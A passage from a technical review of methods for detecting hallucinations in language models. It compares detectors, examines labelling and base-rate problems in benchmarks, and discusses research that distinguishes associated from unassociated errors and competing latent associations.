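|---|---|---|---|
| All high-probability answers | 16.0% | 13.6% | 34.4% |
| Those left after filtering by fragility | 5.6% | 7.2% | 14.7% |
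| Those left after filtering by entropy | 9.2% | 10.8% | 13.3% |

The system would have to decline three quarters of all questions to reach these error rates. Fragility adds little across the full range of answers. After Kim and colleagues controlled for the answer's probability and entropy, the remaining signal had AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.60 in five of six tests with passages. Adding it to a selector that already used probability and entropy didn't improve the overall trade-off between errors and abstentions.

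The method needs only one answer, but the 40 damaged runs take time. On CoQA, ASMI took 6.4 seconds per question in total, compared with 4.1 for the answer's probability alone and 8.7 for semantic entropy. On the shorter SQuAD passages, it was slower than semantic entropy. ASMI also depends on how much the damage affects the model. On BabiQA, switching off heads hardly affected Llama-2-7B, so both right and wrong answers had scores close to zero.

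### Labelling the kind of uncertainty

Each of these methods reduces uncertainty to one number, which doesn't show what caused the uncertainty. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) try to show the cause for models that write out their reasoning. They collect words that express doubt or certainty and translate them into four directions in the residual stream, for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. Comparing each token's vector with these directions shows which kind of doubt it resembles and when that doubt appears in the reasoning.

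The overall score multiplies the average entropy of the reasoning by the strength of the doubt directions at its end. It needs only one answer and no correctness labels. Across three models and four benchmarks, it predicted errors better than established methods, even after adjusting for reasoning length. This adjustment matters because wrong answers are often longer. Steering models along the doubt directions made them hesitate on simple questions, so the directions affect behaviour.

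The labels still need checking because Braun and colleagues define the categories by vocabulary. A high value for missing information means that the model's state resembles words about missing information. The model could be in that state when it has failed to recall a fact stored in its weights, or when it has missed an answer in the document.

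## How well the reported detection scores hold up

An AUROC compares a detector's scores with labels that record which answers are false, so wrong labels distort it. It also depends on which answers the test includes. In 2025 and 2026, several groups repeated earlier tests with better labels or with a separate score for each task, and many of the figures were lower.

### How an answer gets its label

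The simplest method is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it matches a reference answer word for word. It rejects "NYC" when the reference is "New York City".

Many papers instead measure word overlap with ROUGE-L, a score designed for summaries. It finds the longest series of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. Dividing the length of that series by the answer's length gives P, and dividing it by the reference's length gives R. The score is

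F = 2PR/(P + R)

A common rule labels an answer false if F is below 0.3. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model replies "The capital of France is Paris". One of the reply's six words matches, so P is 1/6, R is 1 and F is 0.29, and the rule labels a correct answer false. If the reference is "The battle took place in 1066" and the model writes the same sentence with 1067, F is 0.83 and the rule labels the wrong answer true.

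A third method is to have another language model judge whether an answer is false. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared this with word overlap on 200 Mistral-7B answers that three people also labelled. When GPT-4o mini judged an answer false, the people agreed 74% of the time, compared with 40% for word overlap. Both methods caught 96% of the false answers. The sample deliberately included answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both probably do better on ordinary answers.

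Human annotators also mislabel answers, especially when they have to check them against a long document. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a collection of 3,224 answers with source documents averaging 9,300 characters. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two annotators who agreed were right 89% of the time. A judging model was right 75% of the time. Most of the final labels therefore combine three to six votes.

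Kuleshova and colleagues used GPT-4o to label two of the four collections in their tests of INTRYGUE. In a check on conversational questions, pairs of people agreed 81% of the time, and GPT-4o also agreed with people 81% of the time. These matching figures don't show that GPT-4o is as reliable as a person, because its figure covers only answers on which all three people agreed, which were presumably easier. Relabelling 703 answers with a second judging model changed 9% of the labels and moved the detectors' AUROCs by at most 0.04.

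### How label errors change a score

Label errors that have nothing to do with the detector's score pull its AUROC towards 0.5:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a − b)(true AUROC − 0.5)

Here a is the share of answers labelled false that are actually false, and b is the share of answers labelled true that are actually false. Suppose half of the answers are false and 15% of the labels are wrong at random. Then a is 0.85 and b is 0.15, so a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would score 0.78, and a perfect one would score only 0.85. Random label errors lower every detector's measured AUROC but shouldn't change which detector is best.

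A detector can look better than it is if it makes the same errors as the labels. Chen and colleagues tested a judging model with three examples in its prompt as a detector. Its F1 was 0.69 against human labels, but 0.93 against labels from a judging model with nearly the same instructions. Randomly flipping 15% of the human labels lowered the F1 against them to 0.61. A detector that uses internal states doesn't share a judge's instructions, but both might respond to the same superficial property of an answer, such as its length.

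### Word overlap and the length of the answer

*The Illusion of Progress* measured how much the choice of labels affects detection scores. The table shows AUROCs averaged over three sets of factual questions. Perplexity is based on the average probability of the answer's tokens, and EigenScore measures how much a model's internal vectors differ across several answers to the same question.

| | Word-overlap labels | Judge's labels |
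|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, perplexity | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B, semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B, EigenScore | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, EigenScore | 0.76 | 0.69 |

The largest fall on a single collection was for Mistral's perplexity, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% fall, but it divides the difference by the new score; dividing by the old score gives 31%. For Llama, two of the three methods in the table scored slightly higher with the judge's labels, so word overlap doesn't always inflate a detector's score.

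Answer length explains much of the difference. Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the 0.3 threshold, whether or not they were correct. EigenScore correlates with length at 0.83 to 0.89, so it can predict a low overlap score without detecting whether the answer is true. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no information, raised the AUROC against word-overlap labels from 0.85 to 0.96 on one collection.

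False answers do tend to be longer, though, even by the judge's labels. The next table compares the average AUROC of answer length with that of the same detectors. Its figures differ from those above because the prompts included five example answers.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Perplexity | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| EigenScore | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Length of one answer | 0.67 | 0.69 |
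| Average length of several answers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Variation in length between answers | 0.75 | 0.61 |

For Mistral, counting the words in a single answer works as well as EigenScore and better than perplexity. Semantic entropy beats every length measure for both models, but only by about 0.02. *The Illusion of Progress* didn't test attention-based detectors, which need the same comparison because the lookback ratio and attention divergence both change with text length.

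### Answers written to be false

Some collections avoid the labelling problem by asking a model to write false answers on purpose. The widely used HaluEval contains such answers to questions that come with documents. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that a score based only on the similarity of the answers' wording reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, while a probe on the internal vectors of Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.96. When the model wrote its own answers to the same questions, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.62.

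Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in a fine-tuned detector, which had an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval's deliberately false answers but only 0.66 to 0.67 on two collections of errors that models had made without being asked to. High scores on deliberately false answers are therefore weak evidence that a detector can find ordinary mistakes.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also conclude that all 22 methods they tested are close to guessing on RAGTruth, the collection that Sun and colleagues used for ReDeEP. That claim is hard to accept as stated. They report scores of 0.43 to 0.57, but their table lists one method at 0.78 and another at 0.39. They also read the internal vectors of Llama-3.3-70B, which didn't write any of the answers that RAGTruth's annotators labelled. The 22 methods don't include Lookback Lens, ReDeEP or LUMINA.

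### Three detectors on the same answers

Kuleshova and colleagues ran those three detectors side by side on RAGTruth. The table gives their AUROCs for questions and for news summaries. The last column gives the figures from the ReDeEP and LUMINA papers for all of RAGTruth, which also includes descriptions of data.

| | Questions, rerun | Summaries, rerun | Inventors' figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens, Mistral-7B | 0.73 | 0.60 | – |
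| Lookback Lens, Llama-2-7B | 0.71 | 0.55 | – |
| Lookback Lens, Llama-2-13B | 0.76 | 0.49 | – |
| ReDeEP, Mistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.63 | – |
| ReDeEP, Llama-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.73–0.75 |
| ReDeEP, Llama-2-13B | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| LUMINA, Mistral-7B | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| LUMINA, Llama-2-7B | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| LUMINA, Llama-2-13B | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.86 |

On questions, Lookback Lens was on average the best of the three detectors, but it was the worst on summaries. The scores of 0.91 and 0.89 originally reported for it on Llama-2-7B came from other collections and from passages marked in advance. On summaries, all three detectors scored close to chance for the Llama models. The rerun's results varied by up to 0.08 between random splits of the data, and many of the differences between detectors therefore mean little.

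The comparison comes from Kuleshova and colleagues, who developed a competing method, INTRYGUE. It averaged 0.74 on questions, about the same as Lookback Lens, and 0.63 on summaries, better than all three other methods. They chose ReDeEP's settings using labels for whole answers, while its inventors used token labels. The comparison may understate how well the other methods can perform.

For ReDeEP, at least, two other groups make that unlikely. Chen and colleagues reran it on the RAGTruth test answers that each Llama-2 model had written itself, and got 0.75 for the smaller model and 0.80 for the larger, close to the published figures. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, scored each task separately:

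| ReDeEP, token version | Questions | Summaries | Descriptions of data | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

On questions and summaries, these figures are within 0.04 of those from the rerun by Kuleshova and colleagues. The score for all tasks together is higher than the score for any single task because the tasks have very different error rates. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its descriptions of data, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. A detector therefore gets a good overall score just by rating descriptions of data as riskier than the rest. Dubanowska and colleagues tested a rule that calls every description of data false and everything else true, and it had an AUROC of 0.71.

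The published ReDeEP figures are reproducible, but they mostly measure how well the scores separate tasks. LUMINA's figures may have the same weakness. Yeh and colleagues found that its memory score is higher for descriptions of data than for summaries, which would raise the AUROC on a collection that mixes the two, whether or not the score detects errors within a task.

Simpler methods did about as well in these tests. A logistic regression on Llama-2-7B's internal vectors scored 0.69 on questions and 0.64 on summaries, better than ReDeEP on both. In the rerun by Kuleshova and colleagues, using the answer's probability to detect hallucinations scored an average of 0.70 on questions, ahead of ReDeEP (0.67) and LUMINA (0.69). That baseline apparently multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, which makes longer answers look riskier. Perplexity, which averages over tokens, scored only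 0.53, so length may explain much of the baseline's score here too.

### When few answers are false

In most of these collections, between a third and a half of the answers are false. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose answers with little word overlap, and about 35% of the answers in TRIVIA+ are false. A working service may have a much lower error rate, in which case even a good detector's warnings can be mostly false alarms.

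Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are false. A detector catches 80% of the false answers and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. It raises 40 correct flags and 95 wrong ones, so only about 30% of its flags are right. In general,

share of flags that are right = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

where b is the share of answers that are false, h is the share of false answers the detector catches, and f is the share of true answers it flags. If 35% of the answers were false, as in TRIVIA+, 81% of the same detector's flags would be right.

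Such a detector could still be useful. Someone who checks all 135 flagged answers finds an average of one error every 3.4 checks, compared with one every 20 checks for answers picked at random. Only 10 of the 865 unflagged answers are false. But if the system withholds every flagged answer, users lose 95 correct answers to avoid 40 false ones. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 4%.

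This example also assumes a strong detector. If the scores of true and false answers follow bell curves of equal width, a detector needs an AUROC of about 0.93 to catch 80% of false answers while wrongly flagging 10% of true ones. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.73, Lookback Lens's average on questions in the rerun, would catch only about 34% of false answers at the same false-alarm rate. It would flag 17 false answers and 95 true ones, so 15% of its flags would be right.

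The base rate also affects comparisons that use F1. Chen and colleagues report that detectors get much worse on documents longer than 5,000 characters. A judging model's F1 fell from 0.71 on short documents to 0.62 on long ones, and the fine-tuned detector's fell from 0.73 to 0.50. But 40% of the answers about short documents were false, compared with 28% for long ones. Flagging every answer would therefore give an F1 of 0.57 on short documents and 0.44 on long ones, a larger drop than the judging model's. The fine-tuned detector did get worse on long documents, but these scores are weak evidence that the judging model did.

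### Access, memory and labels

Customers of a commercial model usually can't see its attention or internal vectors, but they can run its answers through an open model, as in the tests of LUMINA and InterpDetect. How well this works depends on the open model. When Chen and colleagues tested ReDeEP on answers from all six RAGTruth models, instead of only those written by the model processing them, its AUROC hardly changed with Llama-2-7B as the processing model (0.75 to 0.74) but fell from 0.80 to 0.73 with Llama-2-13B.

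Outsiders can also use a judging model, which needs only the text. On TRIVIA+, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an AUROC of 0.77 as a judge, while ReDeEP had 0.59 to 0.60. At the threshold Chen and colleagues chose, 37% of the flags from the larger ReDeEP model were right, hardly more than if it had flagged everything.

Attention maps take up a lot of memory because each head has one weight for every pair of tokens. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so storing all the weights for an 8,000-token text at two bytes each takes 1,024 × 8,000² × 2 bytes, or about 131 gigabytes. In the TRIVIA+ test, 14% to 22% of the answers needed more memory than a 95-gigabyte processor has, and Chen and colleagues gave those answers a neutral score. This limitation seems to be partly a matter of programming, although they call it structural. A detector needs only the attention weights from the answer's tokens, which would take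 about 3.3 gigabytes for a 200-token answer in a text of that length.

Probes on internal vectors avoid this extra computation. Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured about 0.1 seconds per prompt for a simple probe and 1.2 seconds for a larger one, in addition to the pass that extracts the vectors.

Probes need labelled answers, including false ones, and *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a theoretical reason. In an idealised setting, learning to detect hallucinations from correct examples alone is equivalent to identifying a language from examples of its sentences, which is known to be very hard. Reliable detection becomes possible if the detector also learns from examples labelled as false. The result concerns detectors that eventually stop making mistakes, so it doesn't rule out a method that uses no labels and is right more often than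 not.

Methods that don't train a classifier may still need labels to choose their settings. When Dubanowska and colleagues tuned ReDeEP for Llama-3-8B on RAGTruth and tested it on Dolly, its AUROC was 0.50. Tuning it on Dolly gave 0.62.

### Model updates and use in products

Updating a language model changes the vectors and attention patterns that a detector reads. The available evidence concerns larger or different changes than a routine update. Lookback Lens did worse when moved to a larger model, as did the H-Neuron classifiers when moved to base models, but both stayed well above chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu got good results on one collection with probes for 12 models, but they trained a new probe for each, so their results show that the training method works across models, not that a trained probe does. A developer would probably have to label fresh answers after each update, if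 only to check the detector. Using a fixed open model to read the answers keeps the vectors comparable, but the updated model's answers may contain new kinds of error.

Researchers at Amazon and Samsung carried out two of these evaluations. Both tested detectors on fixed collections of answers, and neither paper describes a detector running in a product. A trial on live traffic would have to report the share of flags that were correct at the service's own error rate, which a benchmark AUROC doesn't measure.

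## False answers produced by the same process as true ones

A detector can fail even with correct labels and a fair test, because a model produces some false answers by the same internal process as true ones. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that this limits every method that reads internal states. In their view, those states show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, but not whether what it recalls is the right answer.

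The paper's example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training texts. A model that relies on this link may complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which the paper counts as true. Obama studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, but he taught law in Chicago, so the example would work better with "taught". The model may also complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is false because he was born in Honolulu. Both answers draw on the same strong link to his name. By contrast, if a model says that the obscure Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, her name has probably contributed very little to the answer.

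Cheang and colleagues call the Chicago error an *associated hallucination* because a strong learned link to the subject causes it. They call the Portland error, which arises without such a link, an *unassociated hallucination*.

### Sorting false answers by their dependence on the subject

To compare the two kinds, Cheang and colleagues built 12,293 prompts from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each prompt asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, none of which is a relation in the Obama example. LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B completed each prompt, and the researchers checked the answers against the database, using another language model as a judge where simple matching failed.

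They then reran the prompts with attention to the subject's tokens blocked, and measured how far the output distribution shifted, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They counted a false answer as associated if its shift was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its errors were associated.

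This isn't comparable with the much larger share of extraction hallucinations that Yu and colleagues found, because they checked whether the model had retrieved the true answer, not whether its own answer depended on the subject.

Inside LLaMA-3-8B, associated hallucinations looked much like correct answers. The vectors at the subject's tokens were about equally long for both, while those for unassociated hallucinations were about 5% shorter in layers 10 to 15. Attention also carried similarly large vectors from the subject to the last position for associated hallucinations and correct answers. By layer 25, the last-position vectors for different correct answers had little in common, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2, and so did those for associated hallucinations. The average for unassociated hallucinations was still about 0.5. Their vectors receive little information from the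 subject, so they mostly reflect the wording that the prompts share, which a probe can learn to recognise.

### Detection, popularity and refusal

Cheang and colleagues trained separate probes for the two kinds of error, using 1,000 correct and 1,000 false answers for each. The table gives AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B. The last three rows are detectors that don't use internal states.

| | Unassociated | Associated |
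|---|---|---|
| Vectors at the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Vector at the last position | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement between five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The second row uses the same kind of information as SAT Probe. On Mistral-7B, none of the six detectors exceeded 0.63 on associated hallucinations.

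An overall AUROC can hide this failure because, for a fixed score, it is the average of the AUROCs on each kind of error, weighted by that kind's share of the errors. If one attention probe achieved both figures in the table, and 16% of the errors were associated, its overall AUROC would be 0.84 × 0.92 + 0.16 × 0.58, or about 0.87. Cheang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the two kinds separately.

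The mixture depends on how popular the subject is. Among the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated ones. Among the most viewed subjects, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. The associated share of all errors rose from about 1% to 29%. Cheang and colleagues infer that associated hallucinations may make up a substantial part of the errors users encounter, since users often ask about well-known subjects. That seems plausible, although unassociated errors were more than twice as common even for the most viewed subjects. A larger model that stores facts about more of the obscure subjects might make fewer unassociated errors, which would raise the associated share further.

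Training a model to decline questions runs into the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations and to keep its correct answers to 1,000 others. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so it had not learned to tell associated hallucinations from correct answers. Training on associated hallucinations instead raised refusals on that group only to 33%.

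### How much of the result the sorting builds in

Because the sorting uses attention to the subject, we would expect associated hallucinations to depend on that attention and an attention probe to detect them poorly. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for their attention-blocking experiment. They respond that they also corrupted the vectors at the subject's tokens and at the last position, which affected associated hallucinations much as it affected correct answers.

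They call this independent validation, but it is only partly independent. If blocking the attention changes the output, corrupting the vectors it reads from will usually change the output too.

Selecting false answers with large shifts also tends to select confident ones. Hiding the subject causes only a small shift when the model spreads its probability over many common first names, because a similar spread remains. The shift is usually large when the model gives one name 90%, because hiding the subject removes that peak. This selection may largely explain the AUROC of 0.49 for the answer's probability.

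Another problem is that they applied the threshold only to false answers. Every associated hallucination has a shift above the average for correct answers, while correct answers lie on both sides of it. Suppose half of the correct answers lie below the average. A detector that used only which side an answer was on could rank every associated hallucination as riskier than that half and tie with the rest, for an AUROC of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. It would be treating *weak* dependence on the subject as a sign of truth. Some of the reported 0.58 to 0.69 could come from this effect, in which case the probes found even less information about truth than it appears. Comparing associated hallucinations with correct answers that had equally large shifts would remove the problem.

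Even so, the sorting doesn't explain the whole result. If the model's vectors contained a clear signal for truth, separate from recall and confidence, a probe trained on associated hallucinations should have been able to use it. The best one reached 0.69. This is good evidence that ordinary probes mainly measure recall on these questions, but weaker evidence that no signal for truth exists, since probes with more training data or a different design might find one.

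### Confident errors despite available knowledge

A model can produce an associated hallucination without knowing the right answer. It might have learned a lot about a politician but not his mother's name, and give another relative's name instead. Cheang and colleagues didn't check whether the model could produce the right answer under other conditions.

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) made that check in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. They had three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer each question six times, once by always picking the most likely token and five times with some randomness. They treated a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none were, and left out questions with a mix of right and wrong answers. Then they changed the prompt and asked again.

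The models gave false answers to 4% to 24% of the questions they had just answered correctly six times. The highest rates came from prompts that included wrong answers to other questions. But the models also made errors when the added text only asked for factual answers. With such a prompt, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

When Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be factual regardless of any issues in the text, the models corrected 9% to 51% of their errors on known facts, but only about 1% to 3% of those on unknown ones. Part of this gap follows from the definition of a known fact, which is one that the model can supply under some other prompt.

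A later study, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), provides a check that relies less on prompts. It steered the models by taking the difference between the average vectors for true and false answers and adding it to 48 attention heads. This adds no information about the question, so a corrected answer must come largely from what the model has stored. In tests on TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts and 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. The corrections on unknown facts suggest that a few of those facts were in the weights after all, though some of the corrections may have been lucky guesses.

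With milder prompts than in the first study, the error rate on known facts was 3% to 14%. When prompts resembled ordinary use, 9% to 43% of the errors were highly certain, by the standard used in the preamble experiment described in the first section. Some questions seem prone to such errors. In the preamble experiment, Simhi and colleagues compared Mistral's confident errors on TriviaQA under two preambles. The two sets overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size.

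In the tests in *HACK*, certainty-based methods detected false answers well in general but did much worse on confident errors about known facts. A probe on the vectors at layer 15 did only slightly worse on these errors, and it improved slightly when its training data included more of them.

This seems to conflict with Cheang and colleagues' results, but the two groups chose their errors differently. Simhi and colleagues selected cases where changing the prompt made the model's answer wrong and the model gave the wrong answer with high certainty. They did not test whether the answers depended on the subject. A model that abandons a known answer because of the surrounding text may be in a more recognisable state than one that follows its strongest association with a name. Simhi and colleagues also note that they induced these errors deliberately and that errors in ordinary use may have other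 causes.

### Competition between associations

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, try to explain why a model gives a wrong answer when it has the knowledge for the right one. In their example, a model has to choose which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, was associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, yet the model chooses Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that the model links "Warner Bros. Records" more strongly to Clapton, and this link outweighs the condition that rules him out.

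They describe the choice as a competition between *latent keys*, which are unobserved associations that each lead to an answer. (They are unrelated to the keys in attention and MLP layers.) The probability of an answer y to a question x is a sum over keys:

P(y | x) = Σₖ P(k | x) · P(y | x, k)

If the right key k_r reliably leads to the right answer and the wrong key k_w to the wrong one, the odds depend only on which key wins:

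P(right)/P(wrong) ∝ [π(k_r)/π(k_w)] × [P(x | k_r)/P(x | k_w)]

Here π(k) is how common the association was in the training data, and P(x | k) is how well the question's wording fits it. Suppose the wrong association is four times as common, but the wording fits the right one twice as well. Taking the constant of proportionality as 1, the odds of the right answer are ¼ × 2 = ½, so its probability is only one third, because the wrong association is common enough to outweigh the evidence in the question.

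Most of this is Bayes' rule, but it also assumes that the links between wording and keys reflect how often the two occurred together in training. Nobody can check this assumption directly without the training data. Tong and colleagues instead tested its consequences, mainly on ScientistQA, a set of questions in which a model chooses between two scientists.

First, they neutralised single keywords, such as the name of an award, by replacing their input vectors with an average vector. This shifted the balance between the two answers, measured in average log-probability per token, by an average of 0.45 when the model had answered wrongly and 0.50 when it had answered correctly. Neutralising unrelated words had almost no effect. A single keyword can therefore strongly influence both wrong and correct answers. The two groups differed more in how often two keywords pulled in opposite directions,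 which happened in 19.3% of pairs for wrong answers and 13.7% for correct ones.

Three small models then received further training on texts about 50 pairs of fictional people, which varied how often each person appeared with a particular institution. The more often a model had seen a person with the institution, the more a mention of the institution led it to favour that person, even when the prompt said that both people had a link to it. The effect was about nine times as large in one model as in another.

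The best evidence comes from 91 wrong answers for which one keyword strongly favoured the right answer and another strongly favoured the wrong one. Neutralising the keyword that favoured the wrong answer raised the share of right answers from 38% to 52%, while neutralising other words of the same length left it at 38%. Neutralising the keyword that favoured the right answer lowered the share to 15%. Both keywords therefore influenced the answer as predicted. But the models already gave the right answer in 38% of samples, so a method that checks agreement between samples might have flagged many of these errors. The result doesn't show that the same mechanism produces errors that a model repeats every time.

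### Two rounds of perturbation

Since strong keywords appear behind both true and false answers, Tong and colleagues look at what happens after they remove one. Their detector works as follows:

1. Compute m, the average log-probability per token of the model's answer minus that of an alternative answer.
2. Neutralise each two-word span of the prompt in turn and record how much m changes.
3. Delete the span with the largest effect from the text.
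4. Repeat the second step on the shortened prompt.
5. Feed the changes, together with some of the model's internal vectors, to a logistic regression that predicts whether the original answer was right.

Deleting a keyword that led a model to a wrong answer should let the right association take over, while deleting one that led it to a right answer should leave it undecided. In one question, the correct answer was Stephen Hawking, but the phrase "received an honorary doctorate" made a model prefer Peter Higgs by 0.67. Without the phrase, it preferred Hawking by 0.33. In another, the model correctly preferred Shinya Yamanaka by 1.63, and deleting the most influential phrase reduced this to 0.01 without making it prefer the other scientist.

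The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B. The probe reads a middle layer, and SelfCheckGPT compares the answer with other sampled answers. For the "known facts" questions, a separate test had verified that the model had the relevant knowledge.

| | Two-stage perturbation | Probe | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistQA, known facts | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.593 |
| ScientistQA, all questions | 0.794 | 0.646 | 0.580 |
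| TriviaQA | 0.949 | 0.873 | 0.747 |
| Questions about a passage (DROP) | 0.919 | 0.826 | 0.765 |
| Arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 0.747 | 0.806 | 0.790 |

The fall from 0.910 to 0.794 fits the theory, because removing a misleading keyword can't reveal the right answer if the model lacks the fact. The method is also weaker on arithmetic, where its AUROC was about 0.75 for all three tested models. Tong and colleagues suggest that these errors arise over several steps of calculation rather than from one dominant keyword. Combining the method with SelfCheckGPT raised the AUROC on arithmetic to 0.82.

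A detector trained on questions about scientists also worked on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, with an AUROC of 0.931. Detectors transferred less well between types of task. One trained on TriviaQA scored 0.709 on DROP, compared with 0.919 for one trained on DROP itself.

### What the perturbation adds

Tong and colleagues also tested versions of the detector with parts left out. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on ScientistQA with known facts:

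| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference between the two answers' scores only | 0.65 |
| Internal vectors without perturbation | 0.89 |
| First round only | 0.89 |
| Random spans instead of influential ones | 0.89 |
| Full method | 0.91 |

For this model, perturbation raised the classifier's AUROC by only about 0.02 over using undisturbed vectors alone. Choosing the most influential keyword and adding a second round each contributed about another 0.02. The gain was larger for Qwen2.5-7B, where adding the changes caused by perturbation raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.85 on ScientistQA and from 0.63 to 0.83 on the new subjects.

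The figure of 0.89 without perturbation also bears on Cheang and colleagues' argument. It is far above the ordinary probe's 0.73, although both use undisturbed internal vectors. One likely reason is that the classifier receives the model's internal state for each of the two candidate answers and can compare them. A probe on a single answer can detect that the model is recalling something, but it has no other answer to compare. However, ScientistQA gives the model two candidates and several clues, so this result doesn't show that the comparison would work on the short questions about relatives and birth dates.

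The alternative answer is a weak point in the evaluation. On TriviaQA, the model chose between the reference answer and a prepared false one, so whenever it was wrong, the alternative was right. In ordinary use, nobody knows the right answer, and a generated alternative may be wrong too. Tong and colleagues therefore tested a version that uses only the model's own answer. On known facts in ScientistQA, it scored 0.87 for Llama, 0.74 for Mistral and 0.76 for Qwen. Llama's score is still good, but the other two are well below 0.910.

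### Four types of error

The latent-key formula also gives Tong and colleagues a way to divide errors by what went wrong:

- In a *knowledge-deficit* error, the right key doesn't lead to a clear answer, because the model lacks the fact.
- In a *wrong-knowledge* error, the right key leads confidently to a false answer, because the model has learned something false.
- In a *context-distraction* error, the model has the fact, but something in the prompt makes a competing key win.
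- In an *unstable-inference* error, no key clearly wins, and the answer changes between attempts.

To label the errors, they first tested the model's knowledge with a simpler question. On ScientistQA and TriviaQA, a probability below 0.25 for the right answer meant wrong knowledge, and one between 0.25 and 0.75 meant a knowledge deficit. If the probability was higher, they had the model answer the original question six more times. Five or six wrong answers meant context distraction, and two to four meant unstable inference. For the other two collections, they used similar rules based on repeated answers.

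| | ScientistQA, all | ScientistQA, known | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge deficit | 43% | 15% | 37% | 21% | 24% |
| Wrong knowledge | 5% | 0% | 48% | 7% | 9% |
| Context distraction | 35% | 57% | 11% | 47% | 57% |
| Unstable inference | 15% | 26% | 2% | 20% | 10% |

The remaining errors fit none of the types. Tong and colleagues expect perturbation to work best on context distraction, uncertainty measures on unstable inference, and external evidence on wrong knowledge. The results within ScientistQA agree with this. Restricting the test to known facts raises the share of context distraction from 35% to 57%, and the AUROC also rises.

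The pattern does not hold across collections. TriviaQA has the smallest share of context distraction, yet the perturbation method scores highest there, even though about 85% of the errors on TriviaQA belong to the two types that the method should find hard. GSM8K's share of context distraction is more than four times as large, but the method scores lowest there. Tong and colleagues caution that the labels aren't strictly comparable between collections, and distraction in a calculation may be spread over many words. Neither point explains the score on TriviaQA. The classifier may have learned to tell real answers from prepared false ones, which would work whatever caused the error. Measuring the AUROC separately for each type of error would test the theory better.

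The expectation about external evidence has clearer support. A fact-checking model given the scientists' full profiles reached an AUROC of 0.987 on all ScientistQA questions, compared with 0.794 for perturbation. Cheang and colleagues recommend adding fact-checkers or retrieved documents because they don't expect internal states alone to be enough.

### The cost of a second look

Besides the vectors an ordinary probe reads from a single run, the full two-stage method needs an alternative answer, the probabilities of every token in both answers, and an average of 74 altered inputs per question. It took 2.7 seconds per question on one A100 processor. Using attention to choose which spans to test reduced the average to 39 altered inputs and the time to 1.7 seconds, with almost no loss of accuracy for Llama. Like a probe, the method needs labelled answers for training and access to the model's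 internal vectors. Tong and colleagues suggest that customers of a closed model could delete keywords and see how the answers change, but they haven't tested this.

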